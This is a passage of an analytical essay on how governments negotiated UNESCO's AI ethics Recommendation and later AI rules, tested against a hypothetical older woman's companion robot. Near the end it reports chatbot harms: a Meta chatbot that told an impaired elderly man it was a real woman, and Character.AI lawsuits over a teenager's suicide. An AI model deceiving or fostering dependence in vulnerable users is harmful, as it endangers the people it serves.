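If moral argument fails, Coeckelbergh suggests an argument from self-interest, modelled on that of Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought people would accept a government because life without one would be constant conflict. States might likewise accept minimal rules on AI because unlimited rivalry would leave them all worse off. The philosopher Sætra has used Hobbes to argue for a world government, and Coeckelbergh considers a global authority over AI on similar grounds. Rawls would have objected, since he agreed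 with Kant that a world state would either become an oppressive autocracy or fall into repeated civil wars.

A contract based on self-interest would cover some harms better than others. Governments that fear losing control of a military AI system have a selfish reason to limit such systems everywhere, but little selfish reason to care whether a foreign company deceives a lonely woman in another country. The contract would also be what Rawls calls a *modus vivendi*, an agreement that holds only while it suits each party's interests, so a government that thought it had won the AI race might leave.

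Coeckelbergh thinks combining moral and self-interested arguments may be the most realistic course, though he expects limited success without political change. Religious toleration gives some reason for hope. In sixteenth-century Europe it may have been only a truce between churches that each wanted to suppress the other, but many believers now support it as part of their faith. That change took centuries, however, and governments negotiating about AI will have to sign an agreement much sooner.

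## How UNESCO's member states negotiated one text

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all member states, asked for a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI within two years. It adopted the finished text on 23 November 2021. All 193 members supported it, including the United Kingdom and China, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The drafts and a record of the meetings show what governments argued about and which words they changed to reach agreement.

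### From 24 experts to 193 governments

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all the organisation's regions. Working online because of the pandemic, they wrote the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) in six weeks. A public consultation followed from June to August. UNESCO received more than 800 responses online, and over 500 people took part in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops. Together they made more than 50,000 comments. The experts then revised their text into the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which UNESCO sent to governments in September.

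Only 48 member states, a quarter of the total, sent written comments. UNESCO's staff worked these into a new draft early in 2021, and government-nominated experts negotiated it online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) puts attendance at about 300 people, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States, which was not a member at the time, attended as an observer.

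The April session covered very little of the text, so Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, who chaired the meeting, held informal consultations with 130 experts from 70 countries between the two sessions. In a little over 40 hours, they discussed more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, or about one amendment every eight minutes. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense negotiations over every detail of the document. A few paragraphs took hours, so delegates must have dealt with many of the other amendments very quickly.

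Member states had largely finished negotiating by the end of June. The opening paragraphs of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the experts approved on the last day, are almost identical to those the General Conference adopted in November.

About half of UNESCO's members attended the formal meetings, and little more than a third took part in the consultations, where delegates worked out most of the wording. Many governments therefore adopted a text they had not helped negotiate, so its adoption by 193 member states is weaker evidence of shared values than it appears.

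### Which amendments the chair allowed

In April the delegates agreed to discuss an amendment only if it met four conditions that Al Mulla had proposed:

1. It matters a great deal to the countries concerned.
2. It deals with the substance of the Recommendation.
3. It preserves the effectiveness of a non-binding text.
4. It does not repeat an earlier debate, cover something dealt with elsewhere or merely change the style.

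The third condition favoured strong wording, because a government that wanted to soften a paragraph had to explain how the paragraph would remain effective. In June, for example, Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data. A large majority refused, arguing that the Recommendation was non-binding anyway and that delegates had already agreed not to weaken it.

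Al Mulla also set a deadline for amendments. He circulated the draft on 17 May and a version with everyone's amendments on 31 May, and he accepted no new ones after that. Iran proposed a reference to a 2005 United Nations agenda on the information society too late. Russia also missed the deadline when it proposed several changes to the paragraphs on ethical impact assessment, in which officials examine the likely effects of an AI system. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, noted both governments' positions in her report.

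Delegates had two weeks to read more than a hundred paragraphs and draft amendments. Without rules like this, they would probably not have finished in time for the General Conference, but the short deadline suited governments with large ministries. Governments with smaller ministries had some protection because the consultations could not decide anything. Any government could reopen a point in June if someone had submitted an amendment on it in time.

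The table compares five passages in the two drafts of 2020 and in the text that UNESCO (2021) adopted.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and human rights | AI developers respect local customs, in a way consistent with human rights | AI developers follow human rights law, with respect for local customs | The same, but human rights have "precedence" |
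| Human interdependence | "Living in harmony" | "Living in harmony and peace" | "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" |
| Privacy | A right | A right at "the personal and collective level" | A right, with no mention of a collective level |
| Limits on how people define "quality of life" | No physical or mental harm and no loss of dignity | No violation of human rights or dignity | No violation of human rights, fundamental freedoms or dignity |
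| Knowing that one is dealing with a machine | Nothing | Users have a right to tell easily | Users can tell easily, refuse and ask for a human |

### Ubuntu without its name

One of the Recommendation's four values, about "interconnected societies", comes from Africa. Paragraph 23 describes each person as part of a greater whole that "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". When the United Kingdom asked for the paragraph's source, UNESCO's rapporteur answered that Ubuntu had inspired it and cited three writers on that philosophy.

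Only the rapporteur's report attributes paragraph 23 of the Recommendation to Ubuntu. In the Recommendation itself, the delegates recorded the conclusion and left out the theory behind it, which is the method Sunstein describes.

The member states also changed the conclusion. In the May 2020 draft, the greater whole "is diminished when others are diminished in any way". This means that harm to a stranger makes everybody worse off, which is close to what Ubuntu philosophers believe. In the adopted text, the whole thrives when its parts do. That wording is more positive but commits people to less, because it doesn't imply that the whole suffers each time one part is hurt.

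The words "harmony" and "consensus" also disappeared. The September 2020 draft called on people to seek peaceful relations, "tending towards consensus with others", and the adopted text changed "consensus with others" to "care for others". The rapporteur does not record who asked for this. It seems an improvement for anyone who disagrees with a government, since officials can accuse a protester of disturbing harmony more easily than of failing to care. But supporters of harmony, a central idea in Confucian ethics, lost the word from the list of values.

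### Human rights and local customs

The most direct argument about culture was over paragraph 65. In the May 2020 draft, its main point was that AI developers should respect local customs and religious traditions within the limits of human rights. The September version reversed the order and put compliance with human rights law first. By June 2021, the wording was that states should take customs and traditions "into full consideration", but with "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

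Iran and Russia wanted to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the mention of local customs and religious traditions. The other delegates considered the paragraph a delicate compromise and kept both.

Russia's second request does not fit the common view that Western governments defend universal rights while others defend tradition. The rapporteur gives no reason for the request. Russia may have made it because "local" customs often belong to regions and minorities, and a central government may not want anyone to weigh them against its own laws. If so, Russia was objecting to two sources of authority that compete with the state's.

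This sentence ranks human rights above custom less firmly than UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, under which nobody may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights. A government can claim to have shown "due regard" for precedence. Still, it would find it hard to argue from this sentence that custom outranks a right, as it could have tried to do from the May 2020 draft.

Paragraph 11 makes the ranking more useful. The September 2020 draft had called trade-offs between principles inevitable, yet asked people to choose priorities "without compromising other principles", which is impossible in a real trade-off. Under the adopted text, a government that limits a right needs a lawful basis, and the limit must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. If a care service wanted to send the older woman's recordings to her son because she had stopped eating, it would need a law that allows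 this and would have to explain why a visit from a nurse would not be enough.

Governments also argued about whether ethics should have any authority apart from human rights. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published between the two sessions, the human rights organisation GPD objected that a separate ethics of AI suggests that human rights law is inadequate. GPD warned that governments could then use ethics to avoid their legal obligations. Some delegates shared this worry and insisted that human rights law rank as the most important source, with ethics giving guidance on technology that changes faster than the law.

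Several phrases that gave ethics a more independent role disappeared during the negotiations. The September 2020 draft distinguished ethics from law and human rights, and included a warning against neglecting "cultural and ethical pluralism", but the adopted preamble mentions only "cultural pluralism". However, some states resisted pressure towards uniformity. They objected to a passage about "harmonizing" national rules on AI, because countries might learn more from having different rules. The final version refers to "developing" national rules instead.

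### Privacy as a right

Some governments did not want the Recommendation to create rights that are missing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the others conceded two such rights. The September 2020 draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was making a decision, whereas under the adopted text they "should be fully informed". Access to information is also no longer called a right.

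The adopted text still calls privacy a right. The United Kingdom and Singapore asked UNESCO's rapporteur to record that they would have preferred the wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. That wording would let a government interfere when it has a good reason, and would not require it to do anything more. The adopted wording requires states to respect, protect and promote privacy, which could include stopping a company from selling a robot that listens all day.

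A less noticeable change, to the wording on privacy, bears more closely on cultural differences. The September 2020 draft protected privacy "both at the personal and collective level". Some of the people Oguine and colleagues interviewed saw privacy as shared, and that phrase would have suited them. Under the adopted text, which omits the phrase, states should ensure that individuals retain rights over their personal data. The text does include one collective claim, in a new reference to Indigenous Peoples and "the self-governance of their data".

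This was probably the right choice about families, because a joint right to the older woman's data could let her relatives overrule her. But it means the text follows the individualist reading of privacy, which critics call Western.

The negotiators also added a sentence saying that AI should not serve "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Neither 2020 draft contained it. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), AlgorithmWatch welcomed the language on surveillance and regretted that the European Commission's draft AI Act had nothing like it. The rapporteur mentions no objection from China or anyone else. Since the text does not define either practice, a government with a large network of cameras can argue that its surveillance is targeted.

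### Gender diversity and a shorter list of grounds

The delegates spent a long time on gender, which is one of UNESCO's two global priorities. *The Gender Code* (2025) notes that the Recommendation puts gender at the forefront of AI policy, unlike the comparable texts from the OECD and the G20. Under the Recommendation, states should, for example, fund programmes for girls and women and include a gender action plan in their digital policies.

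In June, Russia reopened a paragraph that asks states to promote "gender diversity" in AI research. It proposed "gender equality" instead, or a mention of boys and men. The other member states refused, and Russia asked the rapporteur to record that not all countries recognise the concept of gender diversity.

Russia's defeat was smaller than it looks, because the paragraph is about drawing girls and women into research, and "gender diversity" there mostly means employing more women. Elsewhere the text changed in a way Russia presumably preferred. The September 2020 draft listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should suffer discrimination. The states could not agree on the list in April, so a working group wrote a new one, which the states approved after further consultations. The new list omits sexual orientation and gender identity. It includes race,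 colour, descent, gender, age, religion and disability, and ends with "any other grounds".

The phrase "any other grounds" lets each government interpret the list as it likes. If a lending algorithm rejects a gay man because of his sexuality, he can argue that the phrase covers him. But the list does not mention sexuality, so a government that does not want to protect him can say it never agreed to.

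### Legal personality and Japan's reservation

Governments agreed more readily about the legal status of AI systems. The experts had ruled out legal personality for AI in the May 2020 draft, and the rule stayed in every revision. Under paragraph 68, states should take into account that people or existing legal entities always bear final responsibility, and that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves". UNESCO's rapporteur describes a strong consensus for keeping this rule.

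Only Japan asked her to record a comment. It thought it important to keep the discussion of legal personality open, because there was no international consensus and the question might matter in future. Japan did not request legal personality or block the paragraph. Article 9 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence was similarly meant to keep a discussion going.

Japan gave up little, because states only have to "take into account" the rule when they write their laws, and a recommendation is easier to amend than a treaty if opinion changes. But the episode shows that few governments support the most radical version of the social-partner approach. When experts from 70 countries discussed the question between the two sessions, the most favourable comment on record was that governments should keep discussing it.

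### How the wording made agreement possible

Delegates reached agreement partly by leaving terms open. For example, AI should improve people's "quality of life", and paragraph 14 lets "individuals or groups" define that, as long as this doesn't violate their rights, freedoms or dignity. GPD wanted to remove the phrase because states could apply it inconsistently, but that flexibility gave governments that disagree about what makes a good old age a reason to keep it.

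The word "or" in paragraph 14 causes a problem. The older woman may think the robot makes her life better while her family is sure it makes it worse, and the paragraph gives no way to choose between their definitions of her quality of life. If she is the one who has to live with the robot, her definition should count for more, and the drafters could have said so without imposing a particular idea of the good life on anyone.

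Qualifiers about context also leave governments room. Transparency should be "appropriate to the context and impact", and in cases of serious threats to human rights it "may also require" companies to share their code or data. Singapore complained that this sentence did not specify the recipients, and that sharing might endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The other states kept the sentence, but the word "may" allows Singapore to comply without ever requiring a company to share anything.

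Sometimes the delegates deleted a disputed word. In April they could not agree whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological", a term that would include the people and institutions around the machine, so they settled on "systems". They also disliked long lists, which leave things out and soon become dated, so they moved several from the preamble to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran objected even to the annex because governments had not agreed on what the lists contained.

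Unlike these devices, the precedence of human rights settles which consideration a government should put first. That may be why Iran and Russia opposed it but could accept "quality of life".

A government that lost an argument could have its objection recorded in the rapporteur's report instead of the Recommendation, which allowed delegates to adopt by consensus paragraphs that some of them disliked. By a rough count, the report contains seven such entries for Russia and six for Iran. The other states the rapporteur names are Singapore, the United Kingdom, Japan, Poland and Morocco. Russia and Iran, for example, recorded that their laws had no separate category for whistle-blowers and that a provision protecting them would therefore be meaningless there. Few people who consult the Recommendation will read the rapporteur's report, so to most readers the agreement looks more complete than it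 was.

The record also gives some evidence that these disputes mostly did not follow cultural lines. The United Kingdom sided with Singapore on privacy. Poland and Morocco were both concerned about the phrase "constitutional practice" because they wanted the text to mention constitutions as well. Russia and Iran have different religions and histories, but they often agreed, and both wanted to protect the authority of the state. The report is an incomplete record of opinion, though, since it often refers only to "some Member States" and never names China or India.

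The Recommendation's non-binding form made it easier to negotiate. Near the end, Russia proposed that states should apply it "on a voluntary basis". Several delegates thought this was obvious, but accepted it. When delegates turned to the duties of businesses, many argued against weakening the text because the previous paragraph already included the words "voluntary basis". Russia still recorded a reservation that parts of the text would be difficult to carry out.

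This was a reasonable exchange for governments that cared about strong language, because they could ask for a great deal once nobody had to comply. But they did not get everything, and some wording became vaguer even though the text was voluntary. The September 2020 draft called on states to ensure that companies and others assumed their responsibilities. In the adopted version, states "engage" them so that they play "their respective roles".

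### How precautionary the text is

The Recommendation takes a strict precautionary approach to risk. Under paragraph 25, the "possible occurrence of any harm" to people, communities or the environment is enough to require a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm. Under Hughes's rule, this sets both the threshold of evidence, E, and the threshold of seriousness, S, close to zero.

Nobody could literally apply the requirement to prevent any possible harm. A talking robot might wake its owner from a nap, for example, and the only sure way to prevent that is to take the robot away. The same paragraph therefore limits what is done with AI to what is necessary for a legitimate aim. It also doesn't specify which precaution to take. One country could withdraw the robot and another could print a warning on the box, and both would have assessed a risk and taken a measure.

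The text became more cautious during the negotiations. In September 2020 the experts had reserved only "life and death decisions" for humans. GPD criticised this as too narrow in April 2021 and asked for human decisions wherever AI might seriously affect someone's rights, such as in criminal sentencing. The governments added decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, which was less than GPD had asked for.

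They also added the precautionary principle by name, in paragraph 86. Under it, states should require evidence that an AI application will achieve its purpose, or that its safeguards justify using it. If nobody can provide this evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". This places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, as in the strongest version that Wiener and Rogers describe. But the paragraph is in the chapter on the environment and begins with the energy and data that AI consumes, so the maker of a companion robot could fairly argue that it doesn't apply to loneliness.

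### Companion robots in the final text

The first draft had no provisions on companion robots beyond a call for research into the long-term effects of living with AI. The experts added several after the public consultation. GPD thought guidance on robots was a peripheral issue that drew attention from more important ones, but the governments kept and expanded it.

Under paragraphs 125 to 129, UNESCO's member states should write guidelines on how robots affect relationships between people, with particular attention to elder care, companion robots and chatbots. They should watch for AI that exploits people's cognitive biases. Users must be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates a human or an animal. States should make people aware of anthropomorphism and consider whether to limit it, especially where children are involved.

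The September 2020 draft gave users the right to know when they were dealing with a machine. The governments removed the word "right" but kept the provision, and the adopted text also lets users refuse the machine and ask for a human. That is better for someone who lives alone, provided that a human is available.

These paragraphs acknowledge that people treat machines as companions, which is the behaviour claim from earlier, but mostly describe this as a risk to study and contain. None of them suggests that a robot's company might be good for someone, so the value claim is missing. Paragraph 68 rules out most of the status claim.

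The adopted text dropped the phrases in the September 2020 draft that a supporter of machine partners could most easily have quoted. In the draft, relations between people and robots were to promote "diversity in relationships", which became only "diversity". The draft also warned against threats to harmonious coexistence between humans and "non-humans", which became "other living beings". Its preamble listed the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, the Chinese-led set that includes privacy for AI, but they were gone from the list by the time delegates moved it to the annex. These changes may have had separate causes, and "non-humans" probably meant animals from the start.

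The questions about the older woman's robot show how much the text settles.

| Question | What states should ensure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the recording? | Individuals keep rights over their data | Whether relatives she talks about have a say |
| How human may the robot seem? | She can easily tell that it is a machine | How often it must remind her, and whether it may seem fond of her |
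| Is her attachment a harm? | Research on long-term effects | The answer |
| How much evidence justifies a restriction? | Measures against any possible harm | Which measures |
| Must officials justify keeping the robot from her? | Nothing specific | Whether loneliness counts as a harm |
| May the service send fewer visitors? | Guidelines on how robots affect human relationships | What the guidelines say |
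| Who answers for bad advice? | A person or an existing legal entity | What the maker owes her if it ends support |

The answer in the last row is the firmest. On most of the other rows, Japan and South Korea could write quite different rules and still follow the text.

### Benefits, and who receives them

The Recommendation describes AI as a tool in much more positive terms. Its first aim is to make AI work "for the good of humanity", and its second is to prevent harm. It calls on states to encourage the use of AI to prepare for disasters, spread sustainable energy, preserve endangered languages and improve health. During the negotiations, member states added statements to the preamble that AI has positive as well as negative effects and that all countries can benefit from it.

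Delegates argued about who would receive the benefits of AI. Iran and others wanted the text to mention the right to development explicitly, because of what AI could do for poorer countries. As a compromise, the delegates listed the United Nations' 1986 declaration on that right in the preamble. Iran also wanted the text to condemn "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions, which it said hindered cooperation on AI. Most delegates thought this was outside UNESCO's mandate, and they instead added the words "including through multilateralism" to a paragraph on cooperation.

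The September 2020 draft gave the most technologically advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced. The final text calls this a "responsibility" and requires them to share the benefits of AI. Jecker and Nakazawa use "solidarity" differently, to mean welcoming robots into families and society, and no government is on record as asking for this.

The text is therefore a hybrid framework that combines precaution with a long list of benefits, but it differs from the one Jecker and Nakazawa recommend. It leaves out the idea of relationships with machines, which they took from Japan, and gives much more space than they do to inequality between countries. A government that wants robots in its care homes can defend them under this text as a way to improve older people's quality of life, but the text doesn't support calling the robots members of the family.

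## What later agreements and national laws do with the room left to them

UNESCO's Recommendation leaves most questions about the older woman's robot to national governments, so its effect depends on what they do. UNESCO follows up mainly through the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire that a government completes with UNESCO's help.

### What a readiness assessment asks

The questionnaire covers law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. Officials say whether the country has a data protection law, for example, and supply statistics on matters such as internet access. They also consult people outside government. India's assessment drew on more than 600 participants from government, universities, industry and elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The country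 then normally publishes a report with recommendations.

When Chile published its report, UNESCO was already working with more than fifty countries, some of which had only just begun. By late 2026 the Maldives, India, Cambodia and El Salvador had also produced reports.

Chile gives some idea of what an assessment can change. UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for a year, then recommended how to update the national AI policy and what institutions to build. In May 2024 the government presented an updated policy and a bill to regulate AI. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans those in the highest category, much like the EU's AI Act. The assessment may therefore have prompted the changes, with much of their content drawn from the EU. The government might also have revised its AI policy without the assessment, since the first version dated from 2021.

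The assessments treat differences between countries mainly as differences in progress. UNESCO explains that countries are at different stages of AI development and that the method helps each one find its place "along a continuum of dimensions". This makes sense for a slow network or a missing statute, but little sense for the question of what the robot may tell the woman's son, because a country where families share private matters is not at an earlier stage than one where they don't.

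The published findings are mostly of this practical kind. Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* mentions gaps in infrastructure, regulation and education. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* credits the country with strong data protection and cybersecurity laws. These findings are useful, but a checklist would record that a privacy law exists even if the law restrained companies and not the police.

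### A treaty that lets its parties choose

Although the Council of Europe (2024) wrote its AI convention as a binding treaty, the negotiators left governments a good deal of room.

| Subject | Every party must | Each party decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorities | Apply the convention to them | How to fit the principles into its legal system |
| Companies | Address the risks they create | Whether to apply the convention's own principles or take "other appropriate measures" |
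| National security | Act consistently with international law and respect democratic institutions | Whether to apply the convention at all |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | "Seek to ensure" this | When the context makes it appropriate |
| Bans | Assess whether it needs any | Which uses, if any, to ban |

The convention does not cover national defence. In other areas, parties should match their measures to the severity and probability of harm. Hughes's precautionary rule has a threshold for each of these, but the convention does not set a value for either.

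Parties must declare which option they choose for companies, and may change their choice later. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. If the woman's robot came from a private firm with no public contract, her protection under the convention could depend on which European country she lived in.

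None of the convention's principles mentions local customs or traditions. The Council of Europe dealt with cultural difference mostly by choosing whom to invite. The convention's explanatory report describes the non-European participants as states "sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe". They included Japan, Mexico, Peru and the United States, but not China or any African country.

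Even this group found precise wording difficult. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's own parliamentary assembly said the provisions were general and abstract because they had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. The assembly wanted to narrow the national security exemption and had always held that a treaty should cover private companies. So the disputes that weakened the text were about security and business, among governments that supposedly shared the same values.

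The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The EU and twenty states, including Japan, Canada, Israel, Uruguay and the United States, had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU's does not count towards those three. There is also a three-month waiting period, so if the other four ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

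### China's proposals

China's answer to national differences is based on sovereignty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it proposed that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws. In July 2025 it added an action plan that lists respect for sovereignty among its main principles, and it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

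Under these proposals, a Chinese firm that sold care robots in Chile would have to follow Chilean rules about recordings. This would protect Chile, particularly against a larger trading partner. But if the Chilean police wanted to listen to the recordings, the principle of sovereignty would give the older woman no grounds to object. Under UNESCO's text, she could at least argue that human rights take precedence.

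Poorer countries have reasons unrelated to surveillance to like China's proposals. The Chinese government emphasises access to technology and a larger voice for developing countries, which many of them have long asked for. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States, so a government can evidently support this part of China's programme without accepting the rest.

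### The Paris Call and the Secretary-General's call

The newest declarations leave out most of the disputed values. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a short declaration on the most advanced AI models. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers testing, incident reports and the ability to shut a model down. It does not contain the words "human rights", "privacy", "dignity" or "culture".

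Governments and companies promise to build a common framework for evaluating these models and to publish findings that are not sensitive. Developers promise to install shutdown mechanisms and, "where appropriate", to support outside evaluation. A single phrase leaves room for national difference by defining the safety standards as those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Two countries could honour the agreement with quite different standards. Stanciuc (2026) implies this in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* by noting that there are no shared risk limits.

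The list of signatories differs between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc reports that the United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion.

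Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for AI risks within a year, with wider membership and independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

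According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that this would involve common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for checking risks. He also pointed to two existing bodies, a Global Dialogue that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. Shared evidence could narrow disputes over how likely a harm is, though not over how bad it would be.

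Leaving values out is sensible for extreme risks, but it means neither call offers guidance on AI companions. National lawmakers have had to decide for themselves how to handle these systems.

### Six sets of rules for human-like AI

Human-like AI is a good test of whether national values shape law, because attitudes to machines should matter most there. By mid-2026 several governments had binding rules that apply to it. The table leaves out general laws on data protection and consumer fraud, which also apply to chatbots.

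| Place and law | In force | Telling people it is a machine | Emotional dependence | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Bans from February 2025, notice from August 2026 | At the latest by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No specific duty, but a ban on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability where this is likely to cause significant harm | The ban covers vulnerability due to age |
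| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Clear notice, in the 2025 draft | Anti-addiction measures and protection for older users | No content that encourages unsafe behaviour or triggers extreme emotions |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | September 2025 | No duty in the Act | None | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Advance notice for generative AI | None | None specific to companions |
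| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | A protocol for suicidal users | Reminders every three hours, and limits on sexual content |
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start, and every three hours | A protocol for suicidal users | The same as for adults |

These duties also differ in how they are enforced. A company that breaks the EU's notice rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly €18,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In California, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Japan's Act has no penalties. It asks businesses to cooperate with the government, which can investigate problems and offer guidance.

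China has the broadest rules on emotional attachment to AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The authorities named emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users as risks that earlier law did not fully address.

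The draft that the agency published in December 2025 gives more detail about what regulators feared, although draft clauses do not always survive into the final text. It told providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. It also banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. That ban could express the Confucian concern that people should know who is who, but a rule meant to stop telephone fraud would read much the same.

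None of the six gives AI systems legal personality, so there is almost nothing to compare. The explicit laws on the subject are American. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers or plants. Japan asked UNESCO to keep the discussion open but has not pursued the idea in its own law. The EU has instead strengthened the rules that hold people and companies responsible. Under its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and compensation can include medically recognised damage to psychological health.

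### What the older woman would notice

Suppose the woman talks to her robot for seven hours without a break. In New York, the robot would have to remind her that it is a machine at the start, after three hours and after six. In the EU, one notice would be enough, and perhaps none would be needed if the maker could show that anybody would recognise a plastic robot as a machine. In California, the maker would have to notify her only if a reasonable person would be misled. In South Korea, she would get notice in advance, which might be a line in the instructions. Under Japan's Act, she would have no right to any notice.

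None of these rules settles whether the robot may seem fond of her. China's come closest, since they require providers to guard against dependence. To do that, a provider has to look for signs of dependence, most obviously in what she says to the robot. A New York company that must detect suicidal thoughts faces the same difficulty. A rule that protects her from attachment can therefore give the company a reason to monitor her more closely, and the governments that wrote these rules have at least partly put care ahead of privacy.

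### Does the supposed national stance predict the law?

If Europe and North America are precautionary and East Asia welcomes machines as partners, Western laws should be stricter than Asian ones. Japan and the EU fit this pattern well, since Japan has the mildest law in the table and the EU has bans and large fines.

China doesn't fit the idea that caution about AI is particularly Western. Just Security, an American publication, describes American state laws as fragmented and centred on child protection and suicide prevention. It recommends that the United States learn from China and treat emotional dependency as a risk for every generation, ideally in federal law.

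Gal's spectrum from tool to partner explains these laws no better. South Korea is at the tool end, and its law treats companion chatbots like any other generative AI, which is consistent with seeing machines as tools. But Chinese officials were also moving towards the tool view, and they wrote the most detailed rules on emotional attachment. A government can evidently regard machines as tools and still worry about people becoming attached to them.

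New York is another case that fits neither of Jecker and Nakazawa's regional stereotypes. Since 2022 its Office for the Aging has given several hundred older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that starts conversations and keeps them company. In 2025 the state began to require repeated reminders that such companions are not human. New York therefore both promotes and restrains companion machines, as Jecker and Nakazawa recommend.

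Six laws are too few for a statistical test, and a defender of the cultural explanation could always adjust the stereotypes afterwards to fit the laws. A better check is whether culture explains anything that more ordinary causes do not.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October, alleging that it had knowingly designed a product that made children dependent and had failed to protect them. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of them.

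Garcia campaigned for California's law, and its duties follow the allegations closely. It requires a protocol for suicidal users and gives extra protection to children, the parts of the bill most directly connected with the deaths. An early version would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people using a product, but legislators removed this.

This explains why the law protects older users less, even though they face the danger too. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive difficulties from a stroke, died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. It had told him it was a real woman and given him an address. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI might have helped him more than a rule about teenagers.

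The lawsuits explain much less about Asia. Chinese officials knew about the American deaths, which may have influenced the suicide provision in their draft. But they did not face the same pressure from courts, and they went further than the American legislators who faced it.

### Industry, ageing and state control

Industrial policy best explains why Japan's law is lenient. The Act's purpose is to promote AI research and use, and it is as mild about AI that selects job applicants or assists doctors as it is about AI companions. If affection for robots explained the leniency, one would expect the law to be stricter about uses other than companions. South Korea's law also combines support for industry with a limited set of duties, and the long delay before fines begin suggests that officials did not want to burden companies early on.

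Chinese regulators also have an industry to protect. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) lists the healthy development of these services among the official aims, alongside national security and citizens' rights. The draft did not cover products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. This exclusion is weak evidence that officials cared about dependence only when it affected Chinese people, since most countries regulate what companies sell at home.

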